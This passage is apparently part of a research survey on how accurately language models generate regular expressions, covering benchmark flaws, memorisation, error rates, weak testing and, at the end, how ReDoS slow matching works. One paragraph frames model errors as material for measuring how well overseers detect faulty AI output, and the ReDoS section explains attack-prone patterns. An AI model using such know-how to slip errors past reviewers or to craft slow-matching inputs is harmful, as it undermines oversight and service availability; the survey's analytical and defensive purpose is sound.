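The 762 tasks in *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, by Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues, come from RegExLib, a website where programmers share regexes with a description and a few example strings. The researchers downloaded 4,128 entries in August 2023. They discarded entries that had missing parts or whose descriptions were vulgar, not in English, or too short on detail to understand. They also discarded regexes that search for a single word and regexes that failed their own examples. This left 1,001 entries, with an average of only four example strings each.

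They then wrote more strings so that each task had at least 13 that should match and 12 that should not, except where a pattern has too few possible matches. They ran the regexes again and removed another 239 that failed. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, which uses the same tasks, adds that two researchers did this work and a third reviewed it, with disagreements over less than 2 per cent of the prompts.

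Nearly a quarter of the published regexes that passed their original examples failed a longer list. Some of these 239 may have been reasonable regexes whose descriptions the researchers read differently than the programmer did. But a published regex is probably a poor reference until someone has checked it, and testing with 25 strings can't prove that the remaining 762 are all correct.

### How a right answer counts as an error

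At least three regexes fit the description "The sequence starts with a letter followed by 2 numbers," which comes from StructuredRegex. In the table, a dot matches any character and `[^0-9]` matches any character except a digit.

| Regex | a12 | a123 | a12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[A-Za-z][0-9]{2}` (the reference) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[A-Za-z][0-9]{2}.*` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
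| `[A-Za-z][0-9]{2}([^0-9].*)?` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The reference allows nothing after the two digits. The regex in the middle row matches the literal meaning of "starts with" and allows anything to follow. The one in the last row also allows more text, but not a third digit. A developer could have wanted any of these, but an equivalence check counts the last two as errors. Ye and colleagues note that one extra example, the non-match a123, separates the reference from the literal reading. The regex in the last row also rejects a123, so excluding it would take another non-match, such as a12b.

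Siddiq and colleagues describe the same problem with a request to detect an IP address. If the user had only the older IPv4 format in mind but didn't say so, a regex that also accepts the newer IPv6 format is a correct answer to the request but not equivalent to the reference. They therefore also count how many regexes pass all the test strings. This helps only if the tests leave out the disputed strings, and some don't. One of the 762 descriptions covers numbers "0 through 99.9" and allows "only one preceding zero". Its reference, in shorter notation, is `^[1-9]?[0-9](\.[0-9])?$`. This rejects 01, which has only one preceding zero, and 0.10, which is a number in the range. The task lists both strings as non-matches, so a regex that accepts either one under a different reading of the description also fails the tests.

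Siddiq and colleagues also wrote a refined description of every task and added five example strings. For this task, the refined description specifies a single digit, an optional leading digit from 1 to 9, and an optional period followed by one digit. That answers both questions, but it is almost the regex itself in words, and a developer who could write it might not need a model. In *LLMs and regular expressions*, Cook similarly reports that, in practice, describing a pattern in words was harder than writing the regex. Cook used three different models, and their output sometimes matched the request as worded but not what Cook had intended.

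### Requests with no single right answer

Prasad and colleagues argue that a better model wouldn't solve this problem. Their example is a regex for the countries of "North America". People disagree about whether this includes the Caribbean, and expertise in regexes can't settle this. Even a perfect model and whoever wrote the reference would each have to choose an interpretation. Prasad and colleagues make a similar point about the request "Regex for dates", which leaves open the order of day and month, the permitted formats and the calendar.

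The user's purpose seems to determine which regex is correct. For example, a shop that ships to 12 countries needs a regex for those 12. The correct answer is then the user's decision, which a model cannot infer from the request alone. The user still has to communicate it through examples or a formal specification.

Examples work well when there are few alternatives. The single string 31-12-2025 shows that the day comes before the month. Examples work badly for countries, because knowing that Cuba is included gives little indication of whether Barbados is. Prasad and colleagues point out that with examples alone, the user would have to list every country, which removes the benefit of having a tool write the regex.

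Examples can also leave details of ordinary formats unspecified. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discusses a Stack Overflow request for a regex that validates "Decimal(18, 3)". The user asked for at most 15 digits before the comma and at most three after it, but meant a period, and didn't say whether whole numbers were allowed. The user's eight example strings settle both points by listing 12345.1 and 123456789123456 as matches. But on their own, the examples don't show whether the digit 0 is allowed, because none of them contains a 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that a tool should use the description and the examples together.

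Even together, the description and the eight examples don't fully determine the answer. The regex that Chen and colleagues give as correct requires a digit before the period, but a regex that also accepts .5 fits the description and all the examples too. The only example with nothing before the period is the non-match .1234, which has too many decimal places anyway.

A complete formal specification defines whether each possible string should match. But a regex does the same, and the user can make the same mistakes in writing either one. Prasad and colleagues raise this problem for all methods that generate programs from specifications, since a wrong specification leads to a wrong program. A specification is still useful when it is easier to write or check than the regex, for example when it is a list of separate conditions.

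The argument limits which requests suit a testbed, but many suitable ones remain. Prasad and colleagues themselves set references for four tasks, using their own experience and test cases. One task is to match a valid 24-hour time in the form hh:mm, with two digits in each part, which leaves little room for disagreement. Another is to match variable names made of letters, digits and underscores. What its reference, `[A-Z_a-z]\w*`, matches depends on the dialect. In JavaScript `\w` covers only unaccented letters, digits and the underscore, but in Python it normally includes accented letters too, so the reference accepts né but still rejects én because the first character can't be an accented letter.

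A study restricted to clear requests can measure how often models fail to carry them out, but not how often they misinterpret unclear ones. In StructuredRegex, 20.6 per cent of the descriptions were ambiguous, but this is weak evidence of how common unclear requests are, because the workers who wrote them were describing diagrams, not asking for something they needed.

### Answers that models may have seen

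Because RegExLib is public, a model may have seen both a description and its regex during training. It can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, which makes the measured error rate too low. Memorization can also hide ambiguity in a description. A model that has memorized the entry for numbers from 0 to 99.9 will write a regex that rejects 0.10, although the original description doesn't exclude it.

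Siddiq and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5-Turbo had memorised some entries, because it did slightly better with the original descriptions than with their clearer ones. The evidence is thin, since the difference was less than two percentage points and the clearer descriptions did better on some measures. The researchers planned to release the tasks in a binary format to make it less likely that future models would be trained on them, but the public repository for *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval* now provides them as a plain JSON file and links to a copy on the dataset site Hugging Face. Newer models are therefore more likely to have been trained on them.

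KB13 has a different leak, from its training set to its test set. Locascio and colleagues found that only 45 per cent of its regexes are unique, so more than half of a model's correct test answers will be exact copies of regexes in its training set. In NL-RX, 97 per cent are unique. StructuredRegex keeps the training and test regexes apart, and has an extra test set written by workers whose descriptions don't appear in the training data. Models trained on the dataset scored about 12 points lower on that set, which suggests that they had partly learned how particular people write. These precautions help when researchers train a model on the dataset themselves, but not when they test a general model trained on web text, because all three datasets are online.

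Constructed tasks are easier to protect, because a program can generate new ones after a model's training has ended. The 1,000 published tasks of Hahn and Han may eventually leak into training data too, but rerunning their procedure would produce replacements. Replacing the RegExLib tasks would take much more work, since people would have to write and check new descriptions and regexes.

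## How often models write a wrong regular expression

Researchers who compare generated regexes exactly with a reference have measured error rates from zero to more than 99 per cent. Both extremes come from *A Regex Minimization Benchmark* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 100 short regexes without an error and several small models got more than 99 per cent of longer ones wrong. Recent studies have scored three kinds of task this way: rewriting a regex, inferring one from example strings, and carrying out an instruction on an existing one.

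### Inferring a regex from labelled strings

The newest results, from June 2026, come from Liu and colleagues, who asked models to infer a hidden regex from labelled strings. In the full set-up, the model also gets feedback on its mistakes. The steps below use an invented example in which the hidden regex is `(a(b|c))*`.

1. The model receives up to eight labelled strings. Suppose that ab and acab are inside the language and that a, ba and c are outside.
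2. The model proposes a regex and briefly explains its choice. It might propose `a(b|c)(ab)?`, which fits all five strings.
3. A program checks whether the proposal parses and fits every string so far. If it doesn't, the model sees what failed and tries again, with up to three attempts per round.
4. The program compares the proposal with the hidden regex. In the example they differ, because the hidden regex also matches the empty string, abac and infinitely many others.
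5. The program returns up to 250 distinguishing strings with their correct labels. It groups similar ones, so that `a[bc]ac` stands for both abac and acac.
6. The model explains what was wrong with its last proposal and starts the next round. The run succeeds as soon as a proposal is equivalent to the hidden regex, and fails if that hasn't happened after 12 rounds.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran the models without feedback. In these runs, they gave the models randomly chosen labelled strings, starting with three and increasing to as many as 3,000.

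The hidden regexes were graded by how deeply their stars are nested. For example, `ab` has depth 0, `(ab)*` has depth 1 and `(a*b)*` has depth 2. This depth predicted failure better than the number of states in the smallest DFA. The main experiment used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 21 regexes at each depth over the letters a, b and c, with three runs per regex. At depth 0 every run succeeded, even without feedback. At depth 4 only 2 of 63 runs (3.2 per cent) succeeded without feedback, and 24 (38.1 per cent) succeeded in the full set-up. A simpler version, which returned distinguishing strings but left out the retries and the explanations of past mistakes, succeeded in 15 runs.

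A second set of regexes, adapted from the KB13 dataset, used a notation closer to that of everyday regexes. The full set-up raised gpt-oss-120B's success rate from 38.9 to 74.1 per cent on the deepest regexes in this set, which had depth 2.

Liu and colleagues then compared models on the simpler notation, with one run for each of the 21 regexes at a given depth. Each table cell gives the percentage of successful runs, first without feedback and then in the full set-up.

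| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29 → 62 | 14 → 38 | 14 → 38 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 38 → 90 | 14 → 48 | 14 → 57 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52 → 100 | 14 → 86 | 19 → 76 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 90 → 100 | 71 → 95 | 75 → 86 |

The effort setting, which controls how long GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, mattered more than the choice of model. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 did no better than the open gpt-oss-120B. At the highest effort and without feedback, it solved five times as many regexes of depth 2. In the full set-up, it solved 85.7 per cent of the regexes of depth 4, compared with 38.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120B. An error rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

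These samples are small. If 18 of 21 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 97 per cent. The 75 per cent in the table doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 21, so at least one run may be missing.

The failure rate in this study also understates how often a developer who asks once and uses the answer would get a wrong regular expression. A run in the full set-up can include up to 36 proposals, and it succeeds if any one of them is correct.

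Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the benefit of feedback. Liu and colleagues had the model propose ten regexes at a time and kept the one that best fitted the strings, but this did no better than one proposal per round. The form of the feedback mattered more, as grouping the distinguishing strings raised success at depth 2 from 47.6 to 85.7 per cent.

The depth-4 results are weak evidence of how models do on everyday format checks. GPT-5's short date regex, for example, has depth 0. Depth also depends on how a regex is written. `(a*b)*` has depth 2, but `((a|b)*b)?` describes the same language with depth 1. Some targets in the deepest groups may therefore have simpler equivalents that a model could find instead.

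Other inference benchmarks are easier to pass because they only check whether the answer fits the strings in the prompt. *Reasoning Core* (2025) scores its regex task this way, with a small penalty for length. Joining all the positive strings with `|` always passes this check, but the resulting expression rarely describes the language the strings came from. Early models did poorly even on this check. In *Correct and Optimal* (2024), Valizadeh, Gorinski and colleagues gave StarChat-β, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model, ten tries at each of 23,489 problems, and it produced an expression that fitted all the strings in only 92 of them.

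### Carrying out an instruction on existing regexes

Hahn and Han tested six open-weight models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, on the 1,000 editing tasks of Query4Regex. Each model gave one answer per task. To save memory, Hahn and Han compressed the weights of large models, which may have reduced their accuracy.

The models did best when the instruction was in formal notation and the prompt included five worked examples. These are the results for two of them in that setting:

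| Result out of 1,000 | Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 292 | 283 |
| Does not parse | 539 | 547 |
| Parses but is wrong | 169 | 170 |

Both models have an error rate of just over 70 per cent, but some errors are easier to catch than others. A regex that doesn't parse fails as soon as a program tries to load it, while one that parses but is wrong will run, and only a test or a reviewer can catch the mistake. Of gpt-oss-120B's 453 answers that parsed, 38 per cent were wrong.

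Models made more errors when a task had more operations. Of the answers from gpt-oss-120B that parsed, 67 per cent were correct for tasks with one operation, 59 per cent for two and 39 per cent for three. Hahn and Han found that models commonly applied an operation to only part of the expression or left out the last operation.

Some errors with English instructions probably come from ambiguous wording. With five examples, gpt-oss-120B produced 453 answers that parsed in both formats, but 164 were correct with English instructions and 283 with formal ones. But Gemma 3 27B did worse with formal instructions, giving 202 correct answers compared with 231 for English.

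### Why so many answers did not parse

The share of answers that failed to parse was similar for very different models. The six models, two instruction formats and two kinds of prompt made 24 combinations. In 22 of them, 52 to 58 per cent of answers failed to parse. The share was higher in the other two, both of which used Phi-4-reasoning with English instructions.

Results on simple tasks were not much better. Dividing the share of all answers that were correct by the share of parsed answers that were correct gives the share that parsed. For tasks with one operation, in the best setting, between 47 and 50 per cent of each model's answers parsed. It would be surprising if all six models, some several times the size of others, failed to write a valid regex for about half of such simple tasks.

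Other studies found far fewer unparsable answers, even from the same model. Llama 3.3 70B failed to produce a valid regex in 57 per cent of the editing tasks in the best setting, but in only about 8 to 10 per cent of the rewriting tasks that Jin and colleagues set. Their prompt listed the allowed operators and their syntax, and they cleaned up the answers before parsing them. Even StarChat-β, a much weaker model, wrote valid regexes for more than 99 per cent of the problems that Valizadeh and colleagues gave it.

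Liu and colleagues tested the effect of explaining the notation in the prompt. In their simpler notation, unlike in ordinary regexes, a plus sign means a choice and spaces separate the letters. The model succeeded on 14 per cent of the regexes of depth 1 with a bare prompt, and on 71 per cent when the prompt described the notation and the answer format.

The parser that Hahn and Han used, which comes from the Python formal-language library Pyformlang, may therefore explain many of their unparsable answers. Pyformlang's *Usage* page lists concatenation, choice, star and the empty string as the operators of its textbook-style regexes, and mentions a Python-style version that supports some others. Neither description mentions intersection or complement, which are two of the six operations in Query4Regex. Liu and colleagues use both, and describe their notation as an extension of Pyformlang's.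 An answer that used the usual sign for either operation could have been rejected even if it was otherwise correct.

This is an inference, because Hahn and Han's paper doesn't give the prompt or define the notation that the parser accepted. It's also unlikely to be the whole explanation. About half of the answers to tasks with one operation failed, but intersection and complement would account for only a third of those tasks if the six operations were equally common. Unfamiliar notation alone doesn't explain the failures well either, since five worked examples hardly changed the share of answers that parsed.

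The answers that parsed but were wrong may have the same problem. Pyformlang's textbook-style version treats most other signs as ordinary letters, so it could read a complement sign as a character to match. These models probably misunderstood the task less often than the error rate of over 70 per cent implies, but the published figures don't show how much less often.

### Rewriting a regex without changing its language

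Jin and colleagues asked models for the shortest regex equivalent to a given one. A model can always avoid an error in this task by returning the regex unchanged, so every wrong answer means the model broke a regex that already worked.

One test set has 50,000 short regexes over the letters a to d, and the other has 50,000 longer ones. The short ones have at most 15 letters and operators, while examples from the longer set have 28, 55 and 98. Llama and Qwen answered both sets in full, and the other three models answered 100 regexes from each. Every prompt included five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not equivalent to the original regex, including those that didn't parse.

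| Model | Short regexes | Longer regexes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 98 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 13 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they made far fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made none on the short set, but that set has only 100 regexes, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had mixed results. Without worked examples, it cut Llama's error rate on the short set from 76 to 62 per cent but raised Qwen's from 45 to 56 per cent.

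One of GPT-4o's mistakes made a regex miss a single string. In ordinary notation, the original regex was `a|(a|b)|(a|b)(b|c)`, which matches a, b and four two-letter strings. GPT-4o shortened it to `a|(a|b)(b|c)`, which no longer matches b. The original did match a in two places, but the group `(a|b)` that GPT-4o removed was also the only part that matched b on its own. A correct shortest answer is `(a|b)(b|c)?`.

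Most errors in this benchmark were expressions that parsed but were wrong. Of Qwen2.5 72B's 50,000 answers to the short set, about 21,000 had this problem and only about 2,000 didn't parse. This is the opposite of the pattern in Query4Regex, and fits the idea that a clear description of the notation prevents most parsing failures.

Training on the task can make the error rate very low without making a model reliable. After Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than a million short regexes, it made practically no errors on the short test set, but more than 99 per cent of its answers on the longer set were wrong. T5, a smaller model they trained from scratch, preserved the language of 87 per cent of the short regexes. On a sample of those regexes with the letters swapped around, which doesn't change the difficulty, it preserved the language of only 37 per cent. *Beyond Memorization*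 reports a similar weakness in a related task, building automata. It compares results on 90 published problems and 180 new ones, and attributes most of the models' success to memorization.

A practical case gives much lower error rates. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, worked with the policies that control who may use which files and services in a cloud system. Their program turns a policy into an automaton and extracts a regex for the resources it allows. This regex is exact but often unreadable, with more than 4,000 characters in one example. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to simplify each one and compared the result with the original:

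| Policies | Simplified regexes | Exact match | Little or no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 546 | 497 | 27 |
| Microsoft Azure | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Google Cloud | 100 | 94 | 5 |

This gives an overall error rate of about 8 per cent, which is probably too low for several reasons. Vatsa and colleagues ran the model five times on each regex and kept the best result. They compared strings only up to a limit of 100 or 250 characters, so an exact match doesn't quite prove equivalence. The Amazon policies are variations on 41 originals, so one easy original could add many successes to the total.

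Of the 57 inexact simplifications, 34 shared almost no strings with the original regex and another 15 had an overlap below 20 per cent. A reviewer might still miss many of these errors. Long strings dominate the overlap measure too, so leaving out a single `.*` changes only two characters of the regex but can remove nearly all of the overlap.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The three kinds of task give a model different information, so their error rates measure different abilities. In an inference task, several regexes may fit the strings until the model has seen enough of them. A formal editing instruction determines a single language, and the model has to carry out the operations correctly. In a rewriting task, the model starts with a correct regex and only needs to keep it correct.

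Vatsa and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two tasks based on the same 546 Amazon policies. When it simplified the exact regex, 91 per cent of the results matched, compared with 72 per cent when it had to infer a regex from sample strings that the policy allows. The error rate roughly tripled, although the model and the target languages were the same.

The studies also allowed different numbers of attempts. Hahn and Han scored a single answer, Vatsa and colleagues took the best of five, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to 36 proposals with feedback. An average over these studies would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind it included. For gpt-oss-120B alone, the failure rate is zero for inferring regexes without stars, 62 per cent for inferring regexes of depth 4 with full feedback, and 72 per cent for editing.

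Developers usually ask for a regex that fits a description, which is not quite what any of these tasks involves. Equivalence scoring began with that kind of request, in research on semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary language into a formal notation. In their 2013 work on English queries, Kushman and Barzilay counted a regex as correct if it was equivalent to the reference. Locascio and colleagues kept this standard for neural networks in 2016, and Hahn and Han cite a 2019 system, SoftRegex, that uses a softened form of equivalence to generate regexes. Researchers trained these systems on the particular datasets they then used to test them. The error rates also include faults in the references and descriptions, such as the NL-RX regexes that match nothing, so they give little indication of how often a general model misinterprets a developer's request today.

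GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these experiments. A brief literature search up to December 2026 found no equivalence-scored results for later models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Their error rates on the same tasks are probably much lower. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the error rate on the longer regexes fell from 98 per cent with GPT-4o to 13 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the versions tested are only about four months apart.

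Better models would make the existing benchmarks less useful for studying oversight. If a model gets only two of 100 regexes wrong, a researcher can measure an overseer's detection rate on only two errors. A program can make constructed tasks harder, by lengthening them or nesting the stars more deeply, until the model makes enough mistakes. But those mistakes may not resemble the ones the same model makes in a developer's ordinary requests.

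## Wrong regular expressions that pass their tests

A developer usually has no reference regex and checks a generated one by running it on test strings. A wrong regex passes if it agrees with the right one on all of them. The documentation of *regexbench* (2026), an open-source tool for scoring generated regexes, gives the example of web colour codes, which consist of a hash sign and six characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f in either case. If all the test strings are lower-case, `#[0-9a-f]{6}` passes every test, although it rejects the valid code #1E90FF. Adding more lower-case tests wouldn't reveal the error, because the regex fails only on codes with an upper-case letter.

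This regex passes its tests but wrongly rejects 85 per cent of the 22^6 (about 113 million) possible colour codes.

Testing alone can prove two regexes equivalent only if it covers every string up to the length limit that their DFAs set. Even for the two small DFAs compared earlier, this means testing about a million strings of up to 19 letters.

### How thoroughly developers test regexes

Wang and Stolee (2018), in *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?*, ran the test suites of 1,225 Java projects from GitHub. They recorded every regex that the tests used for whole-string matching and every string checked against it. The projects used regexes this way in 18,426 places in their code, and the tests reached only 16.8 per cent of them.

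The places they did reach yielded 15,096 regexes. Half of these had at most two test strings, and 41.9 per cent had only one. For 39.9 per cent, every test string matched, and for another 32.7 per cent, none did. Only 27.3 per cent had at least one string that matched and one that didn't.

Wang and Stolee also traced each string through the DFA of its regex to see which parts the tests exercised. For example, the DFA that their software builds for `\d+` has five states and seven moves. The string 2 visits three of the states and uses two of the moves. Adding the strings 1001, u and 100u covers all the states and moves. On average, developers' tests visited 59 per cent of the states and used 29 per cent of the moves. The share of moves was low partly because many moves lead to the dead state, and a matching string never uses those.

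A bug in a plugin for the build tool Maven shows what such tests can miss. A developer wanted to match decimal numbers such as 2.3 but wrote `\d+\.d+`, leaving out the backslash before the second d. The regex therefore requires the letter d after the period, so it accepts 0.d and rejects every decimal number. Any test string that it accepted would have exposed the error, but about a third of the tested regexes in the study had no such string in their tests.

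Wang and Stolee suggest that covering every state and move in the DFA could have revealed this bug, but tests with full coverage could also have missed it. The strings x, 1x, 11.x, 0.d3 and 0.ddd3 together use every move, and the faulty regex correctly rejects all five. The string 11.x uses the same move to the dead state as 2.3 would, because the DFA treats every character except d alike at that point. Coverage measures how much of the written regex's DFA the tests use, and that DFA doesn't include the part missing from this regex.

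Generating more strings automatically also brought little improvement. Wang and Stolee used Rex, a tool that produces strings a given regex matches, on 7,926 of the regexes. Rex's strings visited 69 per cent of the states when there were as many of them as in the developers' own matching tests, and 72 per cent when there were ten times as many. Someone would still have to decide whether each string should match.

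All these projects had working test suites, so regexes in general probably get less testing. The data are from 2017 and cover only Java. Developers who now ask models to write their tests may get higher test coverage.

### Tests and equivalence on the same regexes

The 762 RegExLib tasks have about 25 test strings each, many more than most of the Java regexes had. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* reports results for 274,320 regexes that three models generated for these tasks. Each model wrote ten regexes for every combination of task, description (original or refined) and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The study used six temperatures from 0 to 1.

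All three models are old. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from June 2023, Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, and T5, which the researchers had trained on the KB13 dataset, has only 220 million. T5 solved almost none of the tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best. At temperature 0, the refined descriptions raised its pass rate from 24 to 36 per cent. With ten attempts per task at temperature 1, it passed all the tests at least once in 54 per cent of tasks.

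The study scores regexes in three ways:

- **Exact match** is the share of regexes that are identical to the reference, character for character.
- **DFA-EQ@1** is the share of tasks for which the first regex has the same smallest DFA as the reference.
- **pass@1** is the estimated share of tasks for which a single generated regex passes all the tests.

With refined descriptions at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had a pass@1 of 35.83 per cent and a DFA-EQ@1 of only 12.07 per cent. These rates correspond to 273 regexes that passed and 92 that were equivalent to the reference. The other 181, two thirds of those that passed, seem to have been wrong in ways that 25 tests did not detect. Siddiq and colleagues found a similar gap in their shorter paper and concluded that regexes with different meanings can solve the same task.

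The exact-match figure contradicts this reading because, at 38.06 per cent (290 tasks), it is higher than both of the others. A copy of the reference is always equivalent to it, so DFA-EQ@1 should include all 290 copies. The copies should also pass the tests, because the researchers had discarded every task whose reference failed them. If the exact-match figure is right, the equivalence check missed at least 198 correct regexes, and at least 17 correct regexes failed the tests.

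Other results have the same problem. The last row of this table comes from the shorter paper by Siddiq and colleagues and covers Text-DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Description | Temperature | Identical | Equivalent | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Refined | 0 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0 | 24.9 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
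| GPT-3.5 | Refined | 0 | 38.1 | 12.1 | 35.8 |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | Refined | 0.8 | 23.4 | 10.1 | 27.0 |

Identical regexes are equivalent, and equivalent regexes pass the same tests, so the three percentages cannot fall from left to right if the results are consistent. But in every row, the share of equivalent regexes is less than half the share of identical ones.

The researchers estimated pass@1 from all ten answers to a task but did not calculate DFA-EQ@1 that way. This difference is not the cause, because at temperature 0 GPT-3.5's pass rate is the same for one, three and ten attempts. The ten answers to each task therefore either all passed or all failed, and averaging over them gives the same pass@1 as using one answer.

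The cause of the discrepancy is unknown. The code repository of Siddiq and colleagues shows that the tests ran in Python's own regex module, while the equivalence check used a separate Java program. Neither the papers nor the repository's instructions explain the discrepancy.

A sample run of *regexbench* on the same 762 tasks, with an unnamed model, shows how much such details can matter. Its equivalence checker cannot process 13.4 per cent of the references. The share of equivalent answers was 56.2 per cent when undecided comparisons counted as wrong and 74.9 per cent when they were left out. But a similar limit would affect only about 102 tasks, too few to account for the 198 missing copies.

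Whether a regex passes its tests also depends on the matching convention. All the reference regexes pass if a match anywhere in the string counts, but 46 fail if they must match the whole string. Choosing the wrong convention could make at least 17 correct regexes fail, though nothing published shows that this happened.

We therefore can't tell much from these totals about how many of the passing regexes were wrong. All 273 could be copies of their references, in which case none was wrong. If the equivalence count is right and the exact-match figure is not, 66 per cent were wrong. The researchers published the generated regexes, so someone could settle the question by running a different equivalence checker on them.

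### High accuracy and moderate similarity

Çakar and colleagues compared tests and meaning differently, using a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave it only strings that the regex should match and strings that it should not, with no description of the task. Most of the tasks came from software packages, and for these the team recorded the strings that the programs matched against each regex as they ran, much as Wang and Stolee had done.

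On tasks that require a whole-string match, o3-mini's regexes handled 97.1 per cent of the test strings correctly, but their average semantic similarity to the developers' regexes was only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither figure directly measures how many subtle bugs o3-mini's regexes contain, though the gap between them looks like evidence of many.

Accuracy here is the share of strings that a regex handles correctly. In the paper's example, a regex for phone numbers gets four of seven strings right and scores 0.57. A regex that gets 19 of 20 right scores 0.95 despite failing a test. We therefore can't tell from an average of 97.1 per cent how many regexes passed every test. Many probably did, because o3-mini's regexes averaged above 95 per cent on 95.3 per cent of these tasks. The model wrote three regexes per task, so on a task with six or fewer strings, their average can exceed 95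 per cent only if none of them makes a mistake.

Similarity is an estimate based on generated strings:

1. A program removes the loops from the automaton of the developer's regex and follows the remaining paths to produce strings. It chooses characters at the edges of each class, so for `[b-d]` it might try a, b, d and e.
2. It calculates the share of these strings on which the developer's regex and the model's regex agree.
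3. It repeats both steps with strings from the model's regex and averages the two shares.

The program looks for borderline cases, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that the regexes disagree on 35 per cent of ordinary input. A score of 1 wouldn't prove them equivalent either, because removing the loops can hide a difference that appears only after many repetitions.

The instructions to the model also lowered the average similarity. Çakar and colleagues asked for a strict, a balanced and a loose regex for each task and averaged over all three. The strict and loose versions are meant to differ, so at most one of them can be equivalent to the developer's regex.

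A low score can even mean that the model's regex is better. In one task, the developer's regex checks for loopback addresses, the IP addresses starting with 127 that a computer uses to contact itself. It allows any one to three digits in each of the other three parts, so it accepts 127.999.999.999, which is not a valid address. A regex from o3-mini limits each of those parts to 0 to 255. It accepts only about 1 per cent of the strings the developer's regex accepts, but the rest are all either invalid or have unnecessary leading zeros.

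Two methods that don't use a language model help explain the gap. One searches a database of more than 300,000 existing regexes for any that fit the test strings, excluding the developer's own regex for the task. The other, RFixer, starts with a regex that matches everything and repairs it until it fits the strings.

| Method | Accuracy, whole string | Similarity, whole string | Accuracy, partial match | Similarity, partial match |
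|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.1% | 0.65 | 74.9% | 0.38 |
| Database search | 98.1% | 0.57 | 65.1% | 0.42 |
| RFixer | 88.0% | 0.46 | 55.9% | 0.53 |

On whole-string tasks, the regexes from the database were slightly more accurate than o3-mini's but less similar to the target, even though they came from existing code and websites. The low similarity is therefore probably due more to the test strings, which many different regexes fit, than to any weakness of o3-mini. On partial matches, ranking the methods by accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by similarity, so accuracy is a poor guide to similarity.

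Another limitation of the accuracy figures is that the model was tested on the same strings it was given in the prompt. Çakar and colleagues also showed the model its errors and gave it up to three chances to correct them. A model can fit strings it has seen without finding the rule behind them. The same problem arises when a developer pastes test strings into a prompt and then uses them to check the answer.

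### The closest figure to a subtle-bug rate

The sample run in the documentation of *regexbench* comes closer than either study to measuring how often generated regexes have subtle bugs. The unnamed model's answers passed all the tests in 77.0 per cent of the 762 tasks. In 11.6 per cent of the tasks, the answer passed but the tool proved it different from the reference or flagged it as open to ReDoS. That left 65.4 per cent with usable answers. About 15 per cent of the answers that passed were therefore wrong or vulnerable.

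It isn't clear how many of these had the wrong meaning. The tool flagged 12.1 per cent of the model's answers as vulnerable to ReDoS, which could account for all of the 11.6 per cent. Some of the differences in meaning may also be harmless. In Python, `\d` matches digits from every script, including the Arabic ٣, so the tool counts `\d` and `[0-9]` as different, though a developer checking years on an English-language form might never notice the difference.

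Two other features of the run make the figure too low. An answer that the tool could not compare with the reference counts as usable if it passes the tests and isn't flagged, even though it may be wrong. Also, 55.4 per cent of the answers were identical to the reference, which suggests that the model had memorised part of RegExLib. It would probably make more mistakes on new tasks.

The run also comes from early-stage software, and its figures are slightly inconsistent. The tool reports that 180 of the 762 comparisons were undecided, which would make the share of equivalent answers among the rest 73.5 per cent instead of 74.9.

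Any subtle-bug rate also depends on the tests. This one comes from tasks with about 25 test strings each, while the typical tested regex in the Java projects Wang and Stolee studied had two. With only two, more of the same model's wrong answers would pass, so the subtle-bug rate would be higher at the same error rate.

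## Regular expressions that can be made to run very slowly

Some regexes match exactly the right strings but take an extremely long time to reject certain others. Slow matches caused a 34-minute outage at Stack Overflow in 2016 and a 27-minute one at Cloudflare in 2019, according to *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026). Neither outage was caused by an attack, but in a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack, someone deliberately sends a string that triggers a slow match.

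*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar et al., 2024) reviews 35 papers on ReDoS and the regex engines of nine programming languages. It describes an attack as needing an engine that can become slow, a regex that makes it slow, and an attacker who controls the input. Of these, a model that writes a regex usually determines only the regex.

### How matching becomes slow

A backtracking engine tries one way to match after another until one succeeds or all have failed. The textbook example of a regex that can be very slow on such an engine is `^(a+)+$`. The inner plus matches a run of a's and the outer plus repeats the run, so the regex matches any string of one or more a's, as `^a+$` does.

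On the string aaaa, the engine takes all four letters as one run and succeeds at once. On aaaab, it reaches the b, where it needs the end of the text, and goes back to try another way. It tries a run of three and a run of one, then two runs of two, and so on. Four letters can form runs in eight ways:

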